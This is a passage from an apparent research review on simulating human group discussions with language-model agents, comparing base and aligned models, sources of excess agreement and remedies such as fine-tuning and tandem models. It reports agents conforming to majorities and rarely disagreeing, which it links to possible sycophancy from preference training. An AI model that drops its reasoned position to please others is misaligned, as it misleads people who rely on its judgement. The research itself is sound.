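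Models without instruction tuning, from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families, were the hardest to detect. Adding examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts to the prompt made most models harder to detect, and the classifier's accuracy on the best versions of these models was mostly between 75 and 85 per cent. Only the Llama 3.1 8B comparison uses an exact matched pair. The two Mistral models come from different releases, so the difference between them may not be due to instruction tuning alone.

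A model that is hard to detect can still differ from people in what it says. Pagan and colleagues also counted words related to 194 categories of topics and emotions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the models that differed from people in the most categories. These models had picked up the style of social media posts better than the content.

### What base models do badly

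Even if base models often imitate people better, nearly all simulations use aligned ones, mainly because a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue and so does not reliably follow it. Shapira and colleagues got usable predictions by ending each prompt with the start of a data record, so that the only natural continuation was a decision. With a looser ending, the total probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent. Agents in a simulated discussion may have to choose whether to speak, keep to a message length and give a private rating at the end, and each of these steps would need a prompt that a base model can complete.

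Given the transcript of a group discussion, a base model will also continue past its own turn and write the next person's message, so the program has to cut the text off at the next speaker's name.

Kang and colleagues report that base models also sometimes write replies that do not belong in the conversation, and may lose track of what the speaker wants as the conversation gets longer. They present these as known weaknesses and do not measure how often they occur. In one of their examples, a person asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4 and received an evasive answer. The real person then asked which version it was. A base model playing the person instead wrote "How can we make you the me?", while the aligned version of the same model asked a dull but coherent question, "What can you do?"

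Keeping a character consistent is difficult for a related reason. A short persona, such as "a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio", fits many people. A base model asked to play this teacher may portray a different one each time, perhaps a religious conservative in one run and a union activist in another. Kang and colleagues do not consider this an error, since both people fit the description. But it is a problem for a replay, in which each agent must represent one real participant. Aligned models avoid it partly because they portray the teacher more narrowly, which makes them consistent without making them accurate. In the experiments collected by Binz and colleagues, adding a person's age, gender, nationality and similar details to the prompt hardly improved either kind of model's predictions of that person's behaviour.

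Base models can also produce abuse that post-training would have suppressed. Abuse may be realistic in a simulated quarrel, but it is a reason not to let a base model talk to human participants unsupervised. Kang and colleagues propose *tandem models*, in which a base model writes several replies and an aligned model chooses one.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have run the same group discussions with a base model and its aligned version and compared both with human groups. The games had two players, the survey questions involved no interaction, and Kang and colleagues took Reddit turns only from exchanges between two people. *DEBATE* and Shao's replay have the human groups such a test would need, but they started only from aligned models.

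Comparisons of matched base and aligned models give some reason to expect base agents to agree less than aligned ones. Base models keep more of the replies that only a minority of people would give, predict people better once an interaction has a history, and do best on questions that divide opinion.

But using base models would probably not close the whole gap. Their replies also stay closer than people's do to the message they are answering, which might make a group's opinions converge over several rounds. Excess convergence can also occur without post-training, as the mathematical model fitted to the *DEBATE* discussions showed. A group of base agents might also disagree because some of them had lost track of the subject, and measuring only the final spread of opinion would make that group look more human than it was.

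## Other causes: shared models, slipping personas and built-in opinions

A group of base agents would still be copies of one model, with whatever opinions that model had picked up from its training text. Their personas would still leave out most of what makes a real person hard to persuade, and the agents might still side with the majority. Each of these problems could make a simulated discussion too uniform even without post-training. Post-training could also make each of them worse, and the available experiments seldom separate its effects from those of the other causes.

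### One model in every seat

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors cancel out less than people's do. Suppose N members make guesses that are equally reliable and right on average, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho). The average of their guesses is then only as accurate as the average from N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) equally reliable people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the average from four agents is as accurate as the average from 1.6 such people, and adding agents until there are a hundred raises that number only to about 2.

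Agents that share a model can also agree without influencing one another, as Shao's reasoning-mode agents did. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of Qwen agents agreed 99.3 per cent of the time after a debate and 83.6 per cent when each agent worked alone. Many of the questions were easy, which makes agreement likely in any group, so the cases in which most agents started with the same wrong answer are more informative. After a debate, these groups were unanimous on that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, they were unanimous on it 54 per cent of the time for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama. More than half of this false unanimity would therefore have occurred without discussion.

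In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents in the same groups. Their experiment shows how agents from one model can act as a bloc. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired up 24 participants at random. Both partners wrote one sentence describing the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people were students at Chinese universities who wrote in English and earned more money for higher scores. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, which can process images. The table shows the average similarity between participants' descriptions in the last round, partly calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

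| People | Agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues distinguish three regimes, depending on the number of agents. A few agents helped the group to converge, apparently by adapting to the people, although three agents are too few to be sure. With 8 or 12 agents, the group converged less than people did on their own. With 18, it converged strongly again, but towards the agents' wording. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' original wording more than agents moved towards the people's. The group with three agents ended up describing the figure with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares.

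Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to a "shared linguistic prior". Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were already far more alike than the people's, and the agents then changed their wording less from round to round. But a shared starting point was not enough by itself to produce this influence. When the researchers used a smaller Qwen model in the group with eight agents, final similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. They suggest that the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent, which left people free to converge among themselves.

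The three regimes may partly result from averaging over every pair of participants. Pairs of one person and one agent make up 23 per cent of all pairs in the group with 3 agents, 52 per cent with 12, and 39 per cent with 18. If people and agents described the figure differently and nobody adapted, the average would still dip in the middle. The changes in wording show that some adaptation occurred, but there was only one group of each composition, and another group of 24 might have turned out differently.

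Chen and colleagues call the agents' prior "pretrained", but every agent in the experiment had been through post-training. Copies of a base model would also draw their descriptions from the same probabilities, so some of the similarity would probably remain without post-training. Post-training may well account for much of the rest, given how much it reduced the variety of the Olmo models' replies. Researchers could measure this with a small experiment in which a base model and its aligned version each write the first round of descriptions, with no discussion.

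Using several models in one group would make errors less correlated, but the agents might not stay different for long. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studied models talking to themselves and to other models, and found that some traits spread from one model to its partner. In its conversations, a score for agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.279 in the first three turns to 0.688 in turns 18 to 20.

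### Opinions that come with the model

Agents may also converge because the model has built-in opinions that show through any persona. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a Republican agent and a Democratic agent debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, whose whole persona was "You are an American", represented the model's built-in opinion. Before the debate and after each round, every agent privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

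Over 40 debates on each topic, the third agent's rating hardly changed, while the two partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The third agent was closer to the Democrat on every topic except immigration, so the Republican usually conceded more. The partisans moved in the same direction even without the third agent. These results come from a version of GPT-3.5, and two smaller open models behaved similarly.

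In any group that averages its opinions, the members at both ends move towards the middle, so this movement alone does not reveal a built-in opinion. Debates between two Republicans are a better test, because if both start at 2 or 3 on the scale, averaging their views cannot produce a 5. Yet pairs of Republican agents became more moderate, again moving towards the model's built-in opinion, and so did pairs of Democrats. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an English experiment in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised through discussion.

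They then changed the model's opinions. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, and trained the open model Mistral 7B to predict the answers. When they reran the debates with the original personas, all three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effect. Only the model had changed, so this is strong evidence that a model's leanings affect every character it plays. It is weaker evidence that agents drift towards those leanings during a discussion, because the training may have made all the characters more Republican from the start.

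*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, a PLOS One study by Erica Coppolillo, Giuseppe Manco and Luca Maria Aiello, also describes like-minded agents changing position. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, the agents began with the same stance on a polarising topic and often shifted towards liberal positions as they talked. Standard bias tests, which question one model at a time, did not detect this shift, so a researcher cannot rule it out by asking a model for its opinions beforehand.

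An apparent political opinion may sometimes be a general tendency to agree. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, which first appeared as *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, had 100 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Half the agents started out strongly agreeing that it does, and half strongly disagreeing. Agents running on a small Llama model soon shifted to the agreeing side of the scale when they mostly met opponents, even though the two camps were equal in size and followed the same rules. Agents running on a small Gemma model stayed split about 50–50 however the researchers arranged the contacts, unless the prompt also told them what their neighbours thought. In that case they moved, mostly towards agreement.

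Llama agents also shifted towards agreement when only 10 of the 100 agents started on that side and agents met only opponents. This is weaker evidence of a bias than the balanced groups provide, because each of the 90 disagreeing agents heard only arguments for agreeing. Even in the balanced groups, Llama might have favoured this particular answer to the puzzle rather than agreement in general. In earlier work, the researchers reversed the statement and found that the effect depended heavily on the model. Gemma's apparent firmness is also hard to interpret, because an agent already at the end of the scale cannot move any further when it rejects an argument, so it counts as unmoved.

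On factual questions, an agent may refuse its role altogether. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) instructed agents to campaign for or against various claims. On contested claims and the safety of genetically modified food, between 76 and 100 per cent of messages argued the assigned side. But 97 per cent of the messages meant to support a false claim about the MMR vaccine argued that the claim was false. Agents assigned to support a claim about the health effects of 5G asserted it in only 7 per cent of their messages. A simulated public meeting about vaccines would therefore lack people who believe such false claims, who are some of the most likely to attend a real one.

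None of these studies shows when a model acquired its opinions. Base models learn from text written by people with opinions, and scientific consensus is well represented in it. But developers also train models to avoid health misinformation, so a model's refusal to argue against a vaccine may well come from post-training. Taubenfeld and colleagues do show that preference training can shift a model's opinions. When they added DPO on the partisan answers, the neutral agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 0.4, with little loss of general knowledge. Without DPO, even their heaviest training lowered the rating only to 1.9 and damaged the model's knowledge far more. Raters' political preferences could have a similar but weaker effect on commercial models, even though developers do not set out to make them Republican.

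### Personas that slip or are too thin

The model's own opinions matter more when the persona is weak. Baltaji and colleagues assigned nationalities to groups of five GPT-3.5 agents and looked for agents that dropped their assigned identity during a discussion. An agent claimed a different nationality about once in every 200 messages in collaborative discussions, and about once in every 5,600 when the prompt called for a debate. Between 1 and 2 per cent of final answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion. Such lapses would ruin a simulated negotiation, but they are too rare to explain much of the excess agreement.

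Changes of opinion were far more common. In debates, 46 per cent of lone dissenters gave a different answer afterwards, and most of these matched the group's decision. The figure was 44 per cent for dissenters with one ally, so an ally made far less difference than it does for people. Even when all five agents had started with the same answer, 15 per cent of them changed it, though nobody had disagreed with them. Some of what looks like conformity is therefore probably just instability. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) deals with this by also measuring how far agents stray from their assigned position without any discussion, and subtracting that from the drift that occurs with discussion. ("Alignment" in its title means fit to the persona.)

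A stable persona may still have little effect on what an agent does. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave each agent an age, gender, education, region and type of neighbourhood. They asked each agent for its opinion on a statement, such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", and how easily others could change its mind. They then paired agents to discuss the statement, and another language model scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

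Across all seven models tested, pairs with more distant opinions agreed less and pairs that described themselves as more open agreed more, as expected. But agents hardly ever disagreed outright. In the detailed results, from a Qwen2.5 model, pairs with completely opposite opinions had an average agreement score of about 3.6, and fewer than 1 per cent of all conversations scored below 3. Telling agents to take a side, for instance by making one a liberal Democrat, did not solve the problem. Among pairs with opposite opinions, greater openness usually did not increase agreement. Only 6 of 28 combinations of openness produced more agreement than two agents who both described themselves as completely stubborn.

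Mooney and colleagues estimate that opposite pairs should have averaged 1.8, assuming that opponents disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree. People may not disagree that strongly either, especially about Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and the study had no human pairs for comparison. The judge also gave pairs of agents who both strongly disliked something a lower agreement score than pairs who both strongly liked it. Their score was about the same as that of a pair whose opinions were three points apart. The researchers interpret this as incoherence in the agents, but the judge may sometimes have scored whether the agents agreed with the statement instead of whether they agreed with each other.

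The evidence that post-training is not the main problem is stronger here than for the other causes. Demographic details hardly help base models either, and base models seem to be worse at keeping one character consistent. The near absence of open disagreement, however, is what one would expect if preference training had made the agents sycophantic. Mooney and colleagues tested no base models, so they cannot show whether it did.

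### Following the majority for no reason

Agents may also side with the majority when they have no opinion to give up. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) split 50 agents evenly between two meaningless opinions, labelled with random letters such as "k" and "z". At each step, the program showed one agent a list of the others and their opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. There was no discussion, no right answer and no instruction to agree. After about ten turns per agent, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus had reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

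For nearly all the models, a formula that physicists use for magnets described the agents' choices well:

probability of choosing k = ½ × (1 + tanh(b × m))

Here m is the lead of k, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call b the *majority force*. If 30 of 50 agents support k, m is 0.2. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent chooses k 55 per cent of the time. If everyone chose at that rate, the lead would shrink to 0.1. With a majority force of 3, the next agent chooses k 77 per cent of the time, and the lead would grow to 0.54 if everyone did the same. Small majorities tend to grow only when the majority force is above 1. To become unanimous in a reasonable time, a group needs a majority force of about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 2 for 50 agents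 and 3.5 for 1,000.

The majority force usually weakened as groups grew, so each model had a maximum group size at which its agents could reliably agree. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They compare these figures with a limit of about 200 for people, but that number comes from research on how many relationships a person can maintain, and no human group did this task.

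Copying the majority is a reasonable choice when the prompt offers nothing else to go on, so the experiment does not show that agents would abandon an opinion they had reasons for. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies that come closer to testing this. In one, models that compared the lengths of lines perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers when told in the prompt that a group had done so. In the other, groups of 50 agents sometimes held a position contrary to the model's built-in preference for a long time, because early exchanges had happened to produce a majority for that position.

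Majorities do not always win either when agents can exchange arguments. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, which exchanged short messages for eight rounds. The agents answered mathematics problems or gave views on political statements, and the program labelled each message as coming from a friendly or an unfriendly contact. Most groups started with weak opinions and moved towards consensus or two firmly opposed camps. In 11 to 12 per cent of the groups running on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, the initial majority dissolved or lost to the other side. On the mathematics problems, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

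El and colleagues describe these changes with an extended version of the magnet formula, which adds a personal leaning for each agent and separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. In the fitted model, agents moved towards the opinions of friendly contacts more strongly than they moved away from those of unfriendly ones, which favours consensus. Agents with the right answer also had more influence than those with a wrong one. Without influence from other agents, the model predicted opinions no better than chance for three of the four language models. Personas therefore seem to have mattered less than messages once a discussion was under way, although the fitted model may have captured the personas poorly.

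Opinions on the political statements tended to drift to the right, whereas the agents in the echo-chamber study often became more liberal. The wording of the statements may be partly responsible. American conservatives are more likely to agree with one of them, "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". If many of the statements were like this, a tendency to say yes would look like a move to the right. De Marzo and colleagues saw such a tendency when they named the two opinions "yes" and "no" instead of using random letters. The models favoured "yes" so strongly that the magnet formula no longer fitted.

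Post-training alone cannot explain why agents follow majorities, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku were also post-trained and never reached agreement. The majority force rose with a model's general ability, and De Marzo and colleagues link the two. But the more capable models also had different post-training, and the study included no base models. The experiment would be easy to repeat with base models, since an agent only has to complete a list with a single letter.

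## Methods for making simulated groups more like human ones

Researchers can try to make a simulated group more like a human one by rewording the prompt, discarding bad replies, training the model further or using a different kind of model. The easier changes reduce excess agreement or repetition only somewhat. Training on human discussions has brought average convergence close to the human level in some tests, but the simulations still predict particular people and groups poorly.

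### Telling agents to stay in role

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In all three versions of Shao's card-puzzle replay, each agent knew which cards its human counterpart had first picked. With no further instruction, groups reached full consensus 98.7 per cent of the time in chat mode and 100 per cent in reasoning mode. Telling agents to reason from their assigned selection and defend it lowered these rates to 81.7 per cent in chat mode and 96.0 per cent in reasoning mode. Both rates are still well above the highest estimate for people, 57 per cent.

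Shao expected that reminding agents of the original selection at every turn would help further, but with the reminder, consensus was 86.0 per cent in chat mode and stayed at 96.0 per cent in reasoning mode. Across all the outcomes measured, the version with only the instruction came closest to human behaviour in both modes.

This seems to conflict with *DEBATE*, where agents converged much more after the researchers removed the agents' first opinions from the prompt altogether. The difference may be that Shao's agents always had access to theirs. An agent probably needs access to its starting opinion but gains little from repeated reminders. A reminder might even lead it to reconsider. In the small classroom replay, agents' opinions also converged most in the version with reminders.

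An instruction to defend a position also makes every agent stubborn, but people vary in how stubborn they are. A researcher could adjust the wording until the consensus rate matched a human one, but the match would be weak evidence that the simulation works for other groups. The instruction to respond to hostile messages had a similar problem, spreading hostility even to discussions without trolls.

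### Filtering replies and mixing models

Samanta and colleagues built a repetition check into the program that generated their three-person chats. A text encoder compares each proposed message with the same agent's last five messages. If the cosine similarity is above 0.5, the program rejects the message and has the agent generate another, raising the temperature by 0.1 each time to encourage a different message. After five failed retries, it accepts the least similar candidate. In a 12-turn chat, each agent speaks about four times, so the check usually covers everything an agent has said.

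Because the filter compares each agent only with itself, it can't stop agents from echoing one another. It also doesn't act on opinions, so an agent can pass the check by agreeing in new words. The filter may even suppress human behavior, because a lone dissenter often has to repeat the same objection. The minority in the blue-slide experiment had the most influence when it said "green" every time, and an agent playing that role would soon fail the check.

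Samanta and colleagues tested the filter only as part of their whole system. In 16 judgements, people preferred the system's conversations to those of a more elaborate program, ConvoGen, 87.5 per cent of the time when both used GPT-5.1 and 75 per cent when both used Llama 3.3. The programs differed in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the preference. The judges also had no human conversations for comparison.

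Another inexpensive change is to run the agents in a group on different models, which should make their errors less alike. The earlier formula for correlated guesses implies that reducing the correlation between four agents' errors from 0.5 to 0.3 would make their average as accurate as that of 2.1 independent people instead of 1.6. Samanta and colleagues put one GPT-5.1 agent with two Llama agents, but they measured which conversations readers preferred, not whether the mixed groups disagreed more.

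Using different models is also a poor way to reproduce the differences between people. In the simulated disputes over a basketball jersey, Claude's agents never walked away, while more than half of the Gemini disputes broke down. Mixing the two models would add variety, but neither behaves like the people in the experiment. A participant's behaviour would depend on which model played them, so researchers would need to assign models at random and repeat each discussion with different assignments.

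### Training on human discussions

Chuang and colleagues used *supervised fine-tuning*, which here means further training on messages that people wrote in the *DEBATE* discussions. Each training example pairs what a participant knew at some point (their profile, their first opinion and the conversation so far) with the message that the person wrote next. Training then minimises the average of

−log(probability of the human message, given what the person knew)

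This training makes the human messages more probable. The formula has no term for agreement, so any change in how groups converge is a by-product of imitating single messages. The two Llama runs used about 17,000 and 15,000 examples, and each took eight or nine hours on a single graphics processor.

The table shows the average change in spread before and after this training. The first test set has new groups discussing mostly familiar topics, while the second has only topics that were absent from training.

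| Test set and type of opinion | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics, public | −0.085 | −0.179 → −0.106 | −0.326 → −0.145 | −0.348 → −0.118 |
| Familiar topics, private | −0.096 | −0.345 → −0.062 | −0.579 → −0.080 | −0.476 → −0.222 |
| New topics, public | −0.113 | −0.101 → −0.083 | −0.458 → −0.265 | −0.556 → −0.252 |
| New topics, private | −0.081 | −0.468 → −0.116 | −0.673 → −0.298 | −0.624 → −0.201 |

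After training, the private opinions of Llama and Qwen agents converged slightly less than people's on familiar topics, while Mistral's still converged more than twice as much. New topics are the more useful test, because researchers have less need to simulate discussions of a topic if they already have human ones. On new topics, Llama's private opinions converged 1.4 times as much as people's, Mistral's 2.5 times and Qwen's 3.7 times. Llama's public posts had been close to the human figure before training and moved slightly away from it.

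Matching average convergence is also easier than it sounds. Agents that never changed their minds would have a change in spread of 0, which is closer to the human figures than any model's private result before training. Even after fine-tuning, the Qwen and Mistral agents were further from the human figures on the new topics, in public and in private, than agents that never changed their minds would have been.

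Predicting each person's opinion is harder. Fine-tuning reduced the average error in Llama's final private ratings from 1.81 to 0.98 points on the six-point scale for familiar topics, and from 1.82 to 1.04 for new ones. The other two models ended with errors between 1.1 and 1.3 points. Fine-tuned Llama agents were also more likely to keep extreme opinions, as people do. For example, the agent playing the participant who distrusted mainstream news no longer changed its opinion.

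Errors remained large for individual groups. The fine-tuned Llama's prediction of a group's change in private spread was off by an average of 0.56 on familiar topics and 0.72 on new ones. Errors this large can occur even when the average across groups is about right. If one human group's spread rises by 0.5 and another's falls by 0.7, the average change is −0.1, and a simulation that gives −0.1 for both groups matches that average but is off by 0.6 for each group. Some of this error is unavoidable, since the same people might have reached different opinions on another day. Still, a researcher could not rely on these agents to identify which groups will reach agreement.

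The researchers also chose which saved version of each model to use by checking how well it predicted messages from the test groups, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new data.

All three models had already been through post-training. The experiment therefore shows that training on human messages can correct some of an aligned model's errors, but not that post-training caused them. Fine-tuning a base model on the same messages would help to show whether it did.

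### Learning from public meetings

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained models to imitate particular officials, using recordings of hearings at the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, meetings of a Virginia school board and sessions of a New Zealand district council, about 1.7 million words in all. Automatic transcripts often label speakers only as "Speaker_1" or "Speaker_2", so a model cannot learn from them how one person behaves from meeting to meeting. But Zoom highlights whoever is talking, so the researchers used a program that read the name on the highlighted tile to identify speakers.

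GPT-5 then labelled each remark with one or more *action tags*, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification. Human annotators chose the same tag 68 per cent of the time. The researchers fine-tuned three large open models on the transcripts, with and without the tags, and compared them with the original models, which received only a detailed prompt. The table shows two of their measures, averaged over the three kinds of meeting. The untuned models in the table had no tags.

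| Measure and version | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks that a yes-or-no classifier accepts as the imitated person's: prompt only | 26% | 38% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned without tags | 51% | 58% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned with tags | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Attempts to vote or decide when appropriate: prompt only | 17% | 9% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned without tags | 55% | 30% | 32% |
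| Fine-tuned with tags | 47% | 30% | 30% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement on these measures, and the tags added little. Tags did make held-out remarks easier for the models to predict, but some of that gain is expected because a tag indicates what kind of remark comes next.

For two of the models, a much simpler change improved voting more than fine-tuning did. Merrill and Srivastava put times on the agenda and had agents state the simulated time before each remark. With this prompt, the untuned Llama attempted a vote when appropriate 59 per cent of the time and the untuned Qwen 50 per cent. Some unrealistic behaviour may therefore arise simply because agents don't know how much of the meeting is left.

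Fine-tuning also made Llama agents respond less often to questions and requests, with the rate falling from about 83 to 66 per cent. Real officials sometimes ignore questions, and faithfully simulated ones should do so about as often, but the study treats a higher response rate as better. The agents spoke in a fixed rotation, so the training could not affect who spoke or stayed silent.

In a further test, crowd workers saw two four-turn excerpts, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right 45.5 per cent of the time overall: 60 per cent for GPT-OSS, 42 per cent for Qwen and 36 per cent for Llama. Merrill and Srivastava conclude that the simulations were largely indistinguishable from real meetings. But workers who could see no difference would be right about half the time. If the 36 per cent rate for Llama rests on enough judgements, it means that workers noticed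 a difference but thought it made the simulated excerpts seem more human.

Kang and colleagues similarly object to Turing tests in general because a model can win by always giving the sort of reply that judges consider most human, while real people can lose because their replies vary. Four turns are also too few to show how a meeting develops or whether its members agree too readily.

### A base model that writes and an aligned model that chooses

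Base models keep more of the variety in human replies, but they sometimes write something that does not belong in the conversation. The tandem models proposed by Kang and colleagues use an aligned model to catch such replies. Each message takes three steps:

1. The program gives a base model the conversation so far, ending with the next speaker's name, and samples several candidate replies.
2. An aligned model reads the conversation and judges how well each candidate fits.
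3. The aligned model selects one candidate, which the program uses word for word.

The aligned model is not allowed to rewrite the candidate replies, which keeps its own style out of the final reply. In one variant, it writes down what the speaker believes, wants and intends, and then scores the candidates. In the other, it goes through the candidates in order and picks the first that meets every criterion on a list.

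Kang and colleagues tested tandem models on the five collections of conversations described earlier, with an aligned Qwen3 14B model making the selections. The table gives MAUVE scores, where higher means closer to people's replies.

| Collection | Mistral base alone | Tandem with Mistral base | Qwen3 base alone | Tandem with Qwen3 base | Aligned Qwen3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
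| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.64 | – | 0.08 |

On Reddit and in the chatbot conversations, the tandem models scored about as well as the base models alone, and much better than the aligned model. The only large gain over a base model came on MultiWOZ, where people ask for help with bookings. Selection raised Mistral's score there from 0.67 to 0.87, and the replies also came closer to the human mix of requests, information and thanks. But with the Qwen3 base model, selection lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.40. Kang and colleagues say tandem models gave the best overall accuracy and diversity, but the benefit depends on the pairing and the task.

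Selection also reduces variety somewhat. On Reddit, eight replies from Mistral's base model contained the equivalent of 6.2 distinct meanings, and eight from the tandem model contained 5.4. On MultiWOZ, the number fell from 5.1 to 3.9, about the same as for Mistral's aligned version.

In a control experiment, the aligned Qwen3 model both wrote the candidate replies and chose among them. It scored 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 on MultiWOZ, lower in both cases than the same model without the selection step. The benefit of a tandem model therefore depends on having a base model write the candidates.

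These tests cover single replies in two-person conversations, so they don't show whether a group of tandem agents would agree less. That may depend on how the aligned model chooses among the base model's candidate replies, since a preference for agreeable ones could undo the advantage of using a base model. Suppose a fifth of a base model's replies to a proposal are objections, and it writes eight candidates. If the aligned model takes the first candidate that fits the conversation, and objections fit as often as other replies do, a fifth of the messages will still be objections. If it always prefers an agreeable candidate, it will send an objection only when all eight candidates are objections, which happens fewer than three times in a million.

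Tandem agents must also remain the same person throughout a discussion. Kang and colleagues recommend giving the base model a long life story instead of a few traits, and adding any new details it invents to later prompts. They are also exploring ways to limit what a character knows. If one person in ten with the character's background would solve a puzzle, the aligned model would accept a correct solution only one time in ten, and otherwise prompt the base model to try again without that solution. This might stop agents from solving the card puzzle too often, but the researchers report no results yet.

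### What the remedies cost

Tandem models require a base model that researchers can run, and companies often do not release one for their leading closed chatbots. Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights (its internal numbers) or a training service run by the developer. Researchers who want to use either method may therefore have to settle for a less capable model.

Suitable human discussions are also scarce. Chuang and colleagues compared existing collections and found that most lack something a test of opinion change needs, such as private opinions or a record of what each person had read. The collection from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum has 293,297 messages, but it records only whether the person who started a thread changed their mind. Online discussions also overrepresent talkative people. In one large Reddit sample cited by Chuang and colleagues, 1 per cent of users wrote 25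 per cent of the comments, and the silent readers' opinions are unknown.

Collecting better data is affordable for a funded project. At $10 an hour, paying *DEBATE*'s 2,832 recruits for sessions of up to half an hour would cost about $14,000 before fees. But the data are short text chats between Americans, and Chuang and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for other populations, other languages or longer discussions. Researchers may therefore need to recruit human groups for each new setting, although simulation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

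More faithful models are also easier to misuse. A model that reproduces human hostility or prejudice can generate large amounts of abuse, and one trained on named officials can attribute invented statements to them. Merrill and Srivastava warn that simulated meetings could spread misinformation or displace real public participation.

Kang and colleagues argue that harmful output may be necessary for realism when only researchers or other programs see it, for example in tests of moderation. If people take part, the aligned half of a tandem model could filter out the harmful output. That would protect the participants but also remove some of the behaviour the researchers wanted to reproduce.

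### The case for aligned models

Aligned models are still a reasonable choice for many projects. They follow instructions more reliably than base models, are safer in discussions that include people, and predict human behavior better in some situations, such as the first round of a game. A plausible conversation may be enough for trying out a discussion guide or giving moderators practice.

The remedies with the best evidence also use aligned models. Shao tested the role instruction on whole discussions with matching human groups, and Chuang and colleagues tested fine-tuning the same way. No one has yet tested tandem models this way.

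Using an aligned model to estimate how often people would agree is riskier, because its bias has no standard correction. Excess agreement varied widely between models in *DEBATE*, and in Shao's classroom replay the agents converged too little. A researcher would need human groups discussing at least some of the same topics to determine the size and direction of the error.
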